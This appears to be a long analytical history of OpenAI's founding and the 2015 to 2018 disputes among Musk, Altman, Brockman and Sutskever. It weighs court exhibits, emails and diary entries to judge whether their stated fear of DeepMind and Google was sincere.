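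Exhibit 12 also contains Musk's fullest account of his reasons. He wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind", to suggest digital intelligence that everyone could freely use, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." Tolkien's ring gives its owner power over everyone else. Musk offered whatever time would be useful, even if that hurt SpaceX and Tesla somewhat, because he thought AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence and "action should follow belief". He thought he would have to admit publicly that he was closely involved, and he expected this to shock many people.

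In the Freemind letter, Musk raised a new objection to DeepMind, that one owner would hold all the power. The danger he had described to Vance was an accident. Giving everyone access to AI counters a monopoly, but it does nothing to prevent accidents and may well make them more likely, because more people will be handling a dangerous technology. Hassabis made much the same objection in an email to Musk three weeks after OpenAI's launch, calling the plan to open up AI "actually very dangerous". Racing a careless developer or opposing a monopolist could each lead to a new laboratory, but only opposing a monopolist explains why that laboratory should publish its work.

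OpenAI's $1 billion figure dates from November 22, when Musk replied to a draft announcement from Brockman that mentioned more than $100 million. In a passage that OpenAI quoted in a 2024 post about the dispute, Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment, assured Brockman that it was real, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. Musk was using Google's spending to judge how much money would look impressive, which does not by itself show that he feared the company.

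### What the public read in December

The November draft, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, names no rival. (YC Research was YC's nonprofit research arm, and YC AI was the laboratory's working name.) The draft says that AGI, "just like the International Space Station", should be a feat that humankind accomplishes together and the world owns, which is a very different comparison from the Manhattan Project. When Brockman sent the draft to Musk, he explained that he wanted to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company." He thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution, and that the text mainly had to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire.

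On December 8 Musk rewrote the opening of the announcement (exhibit 14), complaining that Brockman might not understand that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Altman sent back his own version an hour later. OpenAI (2015) published the final text, *Introducing OpenAI*, on December 11.

| Version | Wording closest to the race argument | Money |
|---|---|---|
| November draft | AGI should be "owned by the world" | more than $100 million |
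| Musk, December 8 | power should be "not overly concentrated" | not in the passage |
| Altman, December 8 | AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | not in the passage |
| Published, December 11 | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | $1 billion |

Both men's drafts warned about concentrated power, but the announcement published three days later omitted the warning and kept only the hopeful half of the thought. It also replaced the draft's brief mention of "existential risk" with a statement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly."

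The public reason for founding OpenAI was the kind of institution it would be. According to the announcement, when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." A suspicious reader could take this as a reference to Google, since it implies that other leading laboratories would put themselves first. But an ordinary reader could not have learned from the text that the founders were trying to reach human-level AI before anyone else. They promised to work freely with other institutions, encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world.

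The intended audience explains why the announcement named no rival at least as well as it explains why Altman's May email to Musk mentioned Google. Many of the researchers the founders were addressing worked at Google or had friends who did, so the founders had good reason to leave it out. The omission is therefore poor evidence that they did not fear a rival. It does show that in 2015 they made the race argument privately, to a donor, while asking for public support on other grounds.

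The public took OpenAI's openness for a principle, but Sutskever acknowledged soon afterward that one of those other grounds was recruitment. When Musk passed on Hassabis's objection in January 2016, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. Musk replied, "Yup."

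Field quotes exhibit 16 as OpenAI's articles of incorporation, filed on December 8, 2015, and gives the corporation's purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". But the certificate attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which bears a Delaware filing stamp from that afternoon, gives the specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology" related to AI. It does not mention AGI or humanity, and it says that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", where the version that Field quotes has only "distribute". The text reported as exhibit 16 is therefore probably a later, amended certificate. Anyone who relies on it will wrongly think that the founding document included the mission about AGI and humanity, and will miss the promise about open source.

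Altman's plan for dangerous technology is hard to find in these papers. The bylaws filed with the same form have ten articles, with headings such as membership, committees, officers and grants. No heading refers to safety or the release of technology.

### December 11

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it." He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference, held that week. He wanted to raise everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", though the November draft had already named him as research director. Forty-five minutes later, Altman reported that Sutskever had just given his word. He added that the team felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately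 did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

The announcement, published early that afternoon, described free collaboration with other institutions. At 4:41 Musk sent the new staff an email that treated some of those institutions as opponents. He wrote that the staff were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but that they had right on their side and he liked the odds.

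The counteroffers are also the earliest evidence on the question that Altman left out in May. If what he had heard was accurate, Google's laboratory was responding to OpenAI before OpenAI had been announced. OpenAI then raised its own pay in response. Bidding for researchers is how a contest between two laboratories begins, though it is not the same as cutting corners on safety. None of the founders seems to have remarked on the start of this contest. Altman took the news as proof that DeepMind meant to kill OpenAI, and Musk saw it as a reason to phone anyone who was wavering.

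### How much the May email proves

The decision to build OpenAI dates from the last weeks of 2015, when Brockman sent out offers, Sutskever promised to join and the founders incorporated the laboratory. OpenAI's registration form lists January 7, 2016 as the day it first received assets. Altman's email came about six months before any of this, so the founders did not invent their fear of Google afterward to explain why OpenAI existed.

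The email's date doesn't show whether worry about Google led Altman to the idea of a laboratory. His earlier blog posts mention neither a threatening rival nor a laboratory, and the May email introduces both, with the staffing, ownership and pay already sketched out. He may have started to worry about Google and then thought of a laboratory, or he may equally have wanted a laboratory for months and then thought of approaching Musk.

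The main difficulty in interpreting Altman's sentence about Google is that he wrote it to Musk, who was rich and publicly afraid of AI. Readers of Vance's new biography also knew that Musk feared Page. The hypothetical figures below illustrate how much the sentence should change a reader's mind about two explanations. One is that fear of Google moved Altman to start a laboratory, and the other is that he wanted one anyway and used the fear to win Musk over. The reader starts by considering them equally likely.

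If fear motivated Altman, we might assume a 90 percent chance that he would name Google as the company to beat in his first email to Musk about a laboratory. If he simply wanted to build AI, he still had an excellent reason to name Google, so we might put the chance at 75 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2. If we start from even odds, his naming Google raises the probability that fear motivated him from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

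Now suppose that Altman had written the same sentence to somebody else.

| Reader of the sentence | Chance he writes it if fear moved him | Chance if he wanted to build anyway | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fear afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| An investor with a fortune in Google shares | 30% | 10% | 3 | 75% |
| Nobody (a private diary) | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

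Even people who fear a company seldom say so in a diary, so the first chance drops. The second drops much further, because someone who isn't afraid has hardly any reason to write that they are.

The 75 percent figure may be too high, because Altman could have appealed to Musk by dwelling on the danger of AI itself, which the May email barely touches. At 45 percent, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of fear would be two thirds. For the email to be as strong as the imaginary diary as evidence, the figure would have to be 15 percent. That is hard to believe, because it means that Altman, who judged other people's pitches as president of Y Combinator, would have left Google out of this one 85 percent of the time.

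Altman's blog posts slightly lower the probability that he was already growing afraid of Google. In March he had been untroubled by the lead of US companies. If he was growing afraid, there was perhaps a 60 percent chance that he would keep it out of a public post to protect YC's relations with Google. If he wasn't, the chance of his not mentioning such a fear was higher, say 80 percent. The ratio of these chances is 0.75, which multiplied by 1.2 gives 0.9, or a probability of about 47 percent. On these guesses, Altman's writings up to the end of May, taken together, barely change the probability.

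Farrow and Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people about Altman, lean toward the view that his warnings about AI were salesmanship. Marantz says that the scientists most able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so Altman, "according to a lot of people", had to present himself as equally scared. Farrow calls the pitch a "fear-driven argument" and says Altman told Musk that AI could destroy humanity and that safety had to come first. Safety comes first, or nearly first, in the June plan but is absent from the May email. These accounts are retrospective, and many of the sources had fallen out with Altman before they gave them. Musk had even more reason to remember the pitch as salesmanship, because he later sued on the ground that Altman had manipulated him.

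By the same test, Musk's fear looks more sincere. In November Altman was asking him for money, so Musk did not need to persuade Altman of anything when he compared DeepMind to Tolkien's ring. A donor who wants to keep his costs down does not usually volunteer that he sees the matter as life and death. Musk's fear is also on record from before the first email. But the Freemind letter does not rule out that he wanted to own a leading AI laboratory and, having failed to get DeepMind, saw another chance.

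Altman also did not link his change of mind between March and May to any news about Google, such as a new result from DeepMind or a careless act by Page, or to anything else that had happened in between. The only known change is that he was now writing to Musk.

### What the founders gave up

The researchers made the clearest sacrifices. OpenAI's standard offer in November 2015 was $175,000 a year, plus a small stake in each group of startups that YC funded. Marantz says Google offered Sutskever $6 million a year to stay. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered another founder, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million.

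A researcher who only wanted to build AI could have done it at Google, with better computers and for far more money. Choosing OpenAI instead is evidence that a researcher cared about something besides the work itself, plausibly about who would control the result. It doesn't prove this, because OpenAI had other attractions. Sutskever would direct the research of an entire laboratory, and the plan to publish freely appealed to scientists for reasons unrelated to Google. How much people gave up also varied. DeepMind had offered John Schulman about $250,000 in total, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised its founding salaries to $275,000. In return, Brockman asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

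Musk promised much more than he gave. Fortune (2026) puts his donations at roughly $38 million. His adviser Jared Birchall counted $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017, according to The Verge's list of exhibits. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that the $1 billion commitment was "never satisfied—not even close." OpenAI was by then his opponent in the lawsuit, but the other figures support its claim. According to OpenAI's 2024 post, Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else had given over $90 million, so even all the donations together fell far short of the $1 billion announced. The announcement did say that the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years.

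Tens of millions of dollars with no shares in return is still a large gift. Musk's agreement to a charity is some evidence that he wanted more than a valuable company, since otherwise he would have held out for the ordinary corporation he had suggested on November 20. But he also expected a board seat and a strong influence over the laboratory's direction, so his willingness to forgo profit doesn't show that he was willing to give up control.

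As far as the letters show, Altman, who made the race argument most plainly, gave up the least in 2015. He kept his job at YC and lent the project YC's lawyers, name and spare building. He was one of the donors, and has since said that the YC stock promised to recruits was his own. The safety board would have limited his freedom to release what the laboratory built, but he was to be one of the board's first two members.

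### Talent, science and control

Recruiting takes up more of these letters than Google does. The May email moves from Google to the top 50 researchers within two sentences. In June, Altman wanted Musk's public support because it would help with hiring, and in December Musk told the new staff that finding the best people was their most important consideration. The Verge (2024) concluded from the emails that, whatever their motives, both men treated talent and money as the paramount concern. Hiring could serve any of those motives, but the need to hire explains much of the language. Researchers who could earn more elsewhere needed a cause, and both the noble language (AI for all humanity) and the warlike language (outgunned, but in the right) gave them one.

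Ambition is just as visible in the letters. The June mission was to create the first general AI, and the November draft called AGI's development "one of the most important moments in our history". People who write like that want to be there when it happens. Brockman's account of why he joined is about finding a problem worth his time, which fits ambition better than fear of a rival. The same person can be thrilled by a technology and afraid of who else might get it, and the letters don't show which feeling was stronger.

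The founders worried about control from the start, and the person who worried them was sometimes Musk, not only Page or Hassabis. On November 21, 2015, the day before he and Brockman were to have dinner with Musk, Sutskever sent Brockman text messages that later became exhibit 508. He was uneasy about what would come with Musk's money, writing that "since he'll be bankrolling it it'll be hard to stop it".

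## 2016 to early 2018: DeepMind as the reason for more money, speed and control

OpenAI's founders kept writing to one another about DeepMind after they started the laboratory. Over the next two years they used DeepMind's progress to argue for higher pay, more computers, a for-profit company and a merger with Tesla. Two of them also cited the fear of Hassabis as a reason to deny Musk control.

The first exchange was about the January 2, 2016 email that called OpenAI's openness dangerous. The sender's name is blacked out in the published copy, but it may have been Hassabis. The email linked to a blog essay that asked whether AI should be open. Sutskever took the essay to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes far more capable so quickly that nobody can correct its mistakes. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot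 of hardware build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this argument. In the reply that Musk approved with a "Yup", he wrote that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

Within a month of the launch, the founders had accepted that their research could help a worse developer. They concluded that they should publish less as they got closer to building AI, but did not ask whether the world needed another laboratory. In March, Brockman cleared his answers to two Wired questions with Musk. In the first, he wrote that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and in the second, that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. These ideas conflict, because a laboratory that withholds its most powerful technology also withholds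 it from the people who are supposed to keep bad actors in check.

### "Extreme mental stress"

In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at Go, a board game that computers had long played badly. On February 19 Musk wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" rose every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 percent within two to three years, though it might not pass 50. He wanted OpenAI to work with more urgency, do whatever it took to hire the best people, and achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would notice. Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. He wrote that ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role".

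In the same email, which OpenAI published in December 2024, Musk wrote that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This rule makes his estimates less useful as evidence of what he expected. The most informative test of a founder's motives is whether he slows down when a rival turns out to be weaker than he feared. The rule weakens that test too, because a founder who always overestimates rivals will seldom believe that a rival is weaker than he thought.

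Two days later Brockman asked for guidance on pay. OpenAI was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus of $125,000. Ian Goodfellow, whom he wanted to hire, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. Musk replied that they should offer more, because without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

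This is some of the better evidence that Musk was afraid. He was writing to an employee who had asked how much of the donors' money, much of it Musk's, to spend. Pretending to be afraid would have cost him a lot of money for little gain, though employers do exaggerate a rival's strength to make their staff work harder. As in the Freemind letter of 2015, he feared that DeepMind would rule, and he did not mention an accident. In April he wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no "one company or person" would control AI.

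In December 2016 Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was "not on a path to catch up", according to exhibit 559 as Field quotes it. He said that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because there was less sense of urgency. He was not asking these colleagues to fund OpenAI, so he probably meant it. But he had already suggested an ordinary company in November 2015 for a different reason, complaining that the planned mix of salary and stock muddied people's incentives.

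Musk's treatment of OpenAI's staff is harder to reconcile with a fear of DeepMind. He had said that OpenAI would lose to DeepMind without the best people, but in June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to run Tesla's computer vision work. In an email on Field's list, he expected OpenAI's people to want to kill him for it, but wrote that "it had to be done". In October he told a co-founder of Neuralink, the brain implant company, to feel free to recruit from OpenAI.

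### Why computers became so expensive

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers in a long series of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. For years this made it hard to speed up an experiment by adding chips. In an update to Musk on June 12, 2017, Sutskever explained that a large cluster used to help only with running many experiments at once, so an academic laboratory could compete with Google. By 2017, however, researchers could spread one experiment over hundreds of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for this work. One common way is to give each chip some of the training examples and combine the results at every step.

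Sutskever thought 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. Extra chips speed up an experiment only if they can share its work. If an experiment would take 1,000 days on one chip and at most 8 chips can share the work, it takes 125 days. A company with 8,000 chips could run a thousand such experiments at once, but each would still take 125 days. If 100 chips can share the work, the experiment takes ten days, and a laboratory with only 8 chips falls far behind.

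A month later he sent Musk and Brockman a longer letter, "The business of building AGI". He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers find it hard to keep everything in mind and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Hardware speed therefore limits what people can discover in a given year. This was a large change from February 2016, when he had ranked computers well below ideas.

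He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted to reach 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million in purchases and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Google Brain would still have had 20 times as many. He also wanted to grow from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would require less than $10 billion in hardware in total.

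The letter does not show how he reached the $10 billion figure. He did predict that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times, which would have let a small budget buy far more computing. He wrote that in as little as four years there might be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, given the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years to find.

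Most of this reasoning does not depend on a rival, because if AGI needs billions of dollars' worth of computers, anyone who wants to build it needs the money. Sutskever used Google mainly to judge how much was enough, and he did not call the company careless. The letter also asks for an "overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras, which would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". Someone might well want that because they believed the first to build AGI would decide everyone's future, or because they were an ambitious scientist.

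In its March 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that the founders realized in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The documents from 2017 give smaller figures. Sutskever's chips would have cost less than $20 million in the first year, and Brockman's notes from November put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million. In the correspondence OpenAI published, "billions per year" first appears in an email from Musk in December 2018. Exponential growth would have led to such sums eventually, so the 2024 account may simply combine several years of thinking.

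### The negotiation of August and September 2017

On July 13 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a merger with Cerebras and ended up talking about OpenAI's structure. Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his go-between with OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit was the right choice early on but might not be now, and that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons". A week later Musk sent them an article about China as "maybe another reason to change course", so they were already considering a change before he sent it.

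The negotiation began in earnest after OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 on August 11. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". He did not link the timing to any news from DeepMind, and a public victory is a good time to raise money for any purpose.

By the end of August the talks were mostly about who would be in charge. Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would let him have nearly full control at first if he gave the company enough of his time. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They also wanted to raise much more than $100 million. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company. Around the same time he told Jared Birchall,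 who managed his money, to keep withholding his usual $5 million quarterly gift.

The talks resumed in September. A table of proposed shares gave Musk 51.20 percent and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and the other three founders to have one seat each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. With 16 directors, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. On September 15 Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. for the purpose.

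OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published the post while Musk was suing it, so its account deserves some caution. The post also reproduces notes from a September call in which Musk said the new company should be "essentially philanthropic" and that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground." He was planning how to explain the change before anyone had settled its terms, much as Altman had planned his letter about regulation in 2015.

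### From Hassabis to Musk

On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been close to a final commitment the day before when they realized they had made a mistake. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the negotiation had shown them that "absolute control is extremely important to you". He had insisted, for example, on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job.

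They then used Musk's own fear as an argument against his plan. They said OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

The argument treats sole control as the danger, whoever has it. This makes it stronger than Musk's version, which depends on judging whether Musk is a better man than Hassabis. But it also weakens the case for racing. A better person could solve the problem of a bad rival by getting there first, but winning doesn't solve the problem of sole control unless the winner has already arranged to share power. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not seriously considered the implications of success, because it had seemed hubristic.

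They also admitted that they had let the idea of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. Such admissions are unusual in a negotiation and make the letter more believable. They asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They had nearly accepted Musk's terms, even though the worry about control was in Zilis's notes three weeks earlier and Sutskever had been uneasy about Musk's money in 2015.

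Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

### Brockman's diary

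Brockman was keeping private notes, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial, which is online as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. In an entry she dates to September 2017, Brockman called this their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. The next question was "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Accepting Musk's terms, he wrote, would destroy two things, "our ability to choose" and "the economics". (Local News Matters dates the question about a billion dollars to August.)

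Brockman objected both to a dictator and to a bad deal, and both objections led him to refuse Musk. "Our ability to choose" could mean the world's interest in who runs AGI or simply Brockman's own freedom at work. The diary doesn't show that the September 20 letter was insincere, but it shows that avoiding a dictatorship was not his only reason for refusing.

On November 6 Brockman recorded what he and Sutskever had concluded over breakfast, "we truly want the b-corp". He meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him. After meeting Musk, he added that it would be wrong to "steal the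 non-profit from him" and convert it without him, calling this "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Fortune (2026) calls the notes the single most damaging piece of evidence for Musk's claim that his co-founders had deceived him. OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts and said that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to leave for some time, and that they never accepted. On this reading, the line about a lie explains why Brockman would not make a promise he might break. That is a natural reading of the line, but it is less convincing for the passage in which Brockman predicts that Musk's complaint about their honesty will be correct.

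Brockman said in his deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Local News Matters reported that he told the jury a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake was by then worth almost $30 billion. He also testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026) describes his diary entries as a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of what he did or felt. That is a reason not to treat any one sentence as his settled view, including the sentences that make him look good.

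Two other passages in the longer extracts bear on the race argument. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He and Sutskever expected to need $10 billion eventually, but beating DeepMind that winter was evidently not why they wanted a for-profit company. In the other passage, Brockman discussed Musk's refusal to put his personal fortune at risk or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI was going to come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" He seems to have been holding Musk to his own 2015 statement that action should follow belief.

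OpenAI and the judge's summary of the facts both quote Brockman's diary, but none of the quoted passages mentions DeepMind or Google. The competitor in them is Musk, who seemed ready to start an AGI project inside Tesla. The lawyers were looking for remarks about money and the nonprofit, so the omission doesn't prove that Brockman was indifferent to DeepMind. But OpenAI chose its longer extracts to show its founders in a good light, and passages showing private alarm about Hassabis would have helped.

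### January and February 2018

By OpenAI's account, Musk began pressing for a merger with Tesla within weeks of the September break. Another plan, for a time, was to raise money through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new digital currency to the public. OpenAI says Musk agreed in mid-January that it should try to raise $10 billion this way. On January 21 Altman warned him that members of the safety team had many concerns about the idea.

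On January 31, 2018, Karpathy, now at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called it an imperfect measure. Forty-two minutes later Musk wrote to OpenAI's founders that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Without immediate and dramatic action, he wrote, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". He rejected a proposed coin offering and wrote that the only paths he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or of both.

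A count of conference papers is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Brockman answered that OpenAI didn't encourage people to write papers. The chart also can't have prompted the Tesla plan, because Brockman's notes from November already discuss that plan. Musk may have been worried for months and used the chart to raise the issue.

Karpathy made the case for Tesla that night. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, he wrote, and might now be half a billion dollars a year, which Google's parent company could easily afford out of a profit of around $20 billion. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and possibly even sufficient. OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise money on that scale, and building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract it from research. The most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla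 as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla to finish a self-driving car within two or three years, and the sales would pay for AI research. (The judge's order credits Musk with the "cash cow" phrase, but Musk was forwarding Karpathy's email.)

Karpathy also asked how adding another laboratory would affect its rival, a question Altman had skipped in 2015. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. He took this as a reason to find more money, though it is equally a reason to stop publishing or to close.

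Brockman had replied to Musk an hour earlier. He agreed that they had to change direction, but wanted "a major expansion of OpenAI" itself, with custom hardware, a massive data center and 900 employees by the end of 2020. His letter continued:

- "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and to keep it they must try their best to remain a nonprofit.
- They should put more effort into safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".
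- They should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook. The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was preferable to dying in a nuclear war. Brockman meant that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race.

This is the clearest statement in these letters that losing to the rival might be better than winning carelessly, and OpenAI made a similar public promise in its Charter that April. But Brockman was writing to a donor who had threatened to leave, and he described the moral high ground as a tool. He had also written in November that he truly wanted a for-profit company. "Try our best to remain a non-profit" is consistent with that only if he thought they might fail.

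On February 1, Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and wrote that Karpathy was "exactly right". He said Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance of being a counterweight was small. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. On February 20, Musk resigned from the board and told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020, and the payments he made after resigning came to just under $10 million.

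In text messages from that month, which Field lists as exhibit 761, Musk told Zilis that he would actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he focused on Tesla's AI. Zilis was more worried about Hassabis. She wrote that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that slowing him down was the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down "in a meaningful way".

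### The same premise and several plans

| Date | Speaker | Rival | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2, 2016 | Sutskever | An unscrupulous developer with a lot of hardware | Share less science as AI gets closer |
| February 19, 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Hire the best people and work with more urgency |
| February 22, 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | Pay researchers whatever it takes |
| December 2016 | Musk | DeepMind | The nonprofit form may have been a mistake |
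| July 12, 2017 | Sutskever | Google and Facebook | Buy 5,000 GPUs and secure a hardware lead |
| July 21, 2017 | Musk | China | Another reason to change course |
| September 20, 2017 | Sutskever and Brockman | Hassabis, and then Musk | Do not give Musk a path to sole control |
| January 31, 2018 | Musk | Google | Expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work or both |
| January 31, 2018 | Brockman | Google | Expand OpenAI and try to keep it a nonprofit |
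| January 31, 2018 | Karpathy | Google | Attach OpenAI to Tesla |
| February 1, 2018 | Musk | Google | Only Tesla has a chance |
| February 2018 | Zilis | Hassabis | Slow him down |

Most of these conclusions suited the people who drew them. Musk decided that OpenAI should join his own company, and Karpathy, who worked there, agreed. Sutskever directed the research and wanted more computers for it. Brockman helped to run OpenAI and wanted it to grow. He and Sutskever refused to give Musk control at about the time Brockman was writing that Musk's terms would ruin the economics. Since they drew incompatible conclusions from the same fact, something else must have influenced them, and a suspicious reader will think it was what each of them already wanted.

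People who sincerely share a fear often disagree about the remedy. A surgeon and a radiologist may agree that a patient has a tumor, but the surgeon is more likely to recommend surgery. Each founder also knew his own intentions better than anyone else's, and could honestly think that AGI would be safest with him.

The pattern is therefore only modest evidence of rationalization. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance of such self-serving disagreement if the founders were rationalizing, and a 60 percent chance if they were sincerely afraid. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 50 percent probability of rationalization to 60 percent. Some entries are also evidence against it. Musk's advice to pay more in February 2016 was likely to cost him money. In the September letter, Sutskever and Brockman said they were happy to give up equity and personal control to work with Musk, though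 they never had to do so.

Fear and self-interest may also have settled different questions. The belief that Google was dangerous and far ahead may really have persuaded all of its opponents that they needed a bigger organization. But that belief didn't determine whether the organization should belong to Tesla, a charity or a company in which they held shares, and it didn't require them to build AI at all. By February 2018 Musk had called OpenAI's failure certain, and Karpathy had suggested that its research might be helping Google. Yet nobody in these emails proposed closing OpenAI or sending its safety researchers to work with DeepMind.

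## 2017: China is named as a rival

On July 21, 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article headlined "Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030". According to OpenAI's later summary, China planned to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk wrote that China "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman replied the same day that he agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date.

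The exchange became exhibit 631 at the trial. According to The Verge, Musk also used the thread to thank Brockman, Sutskever and others for their work by offering them Tesla cars that were not on sale to the public.

Musk's word "another" was accurate, because the founders were already planning a for-profit company. He and Brockman had discussed the change on July 13. On the afternoon of July 20, hours before Musk forwarded the article, Sutskever sent a regular update that listed designing the for-profit structure and negotiating a merger with Cerebras, the chip startup, as upcoming work. Brockman's second stage, which included hardware, almost certainly came from that plan. In the timeline in its 2024 post, which published the exchange, OpenAI attributes the for-profit plan to the cost of computers and does not mention China.

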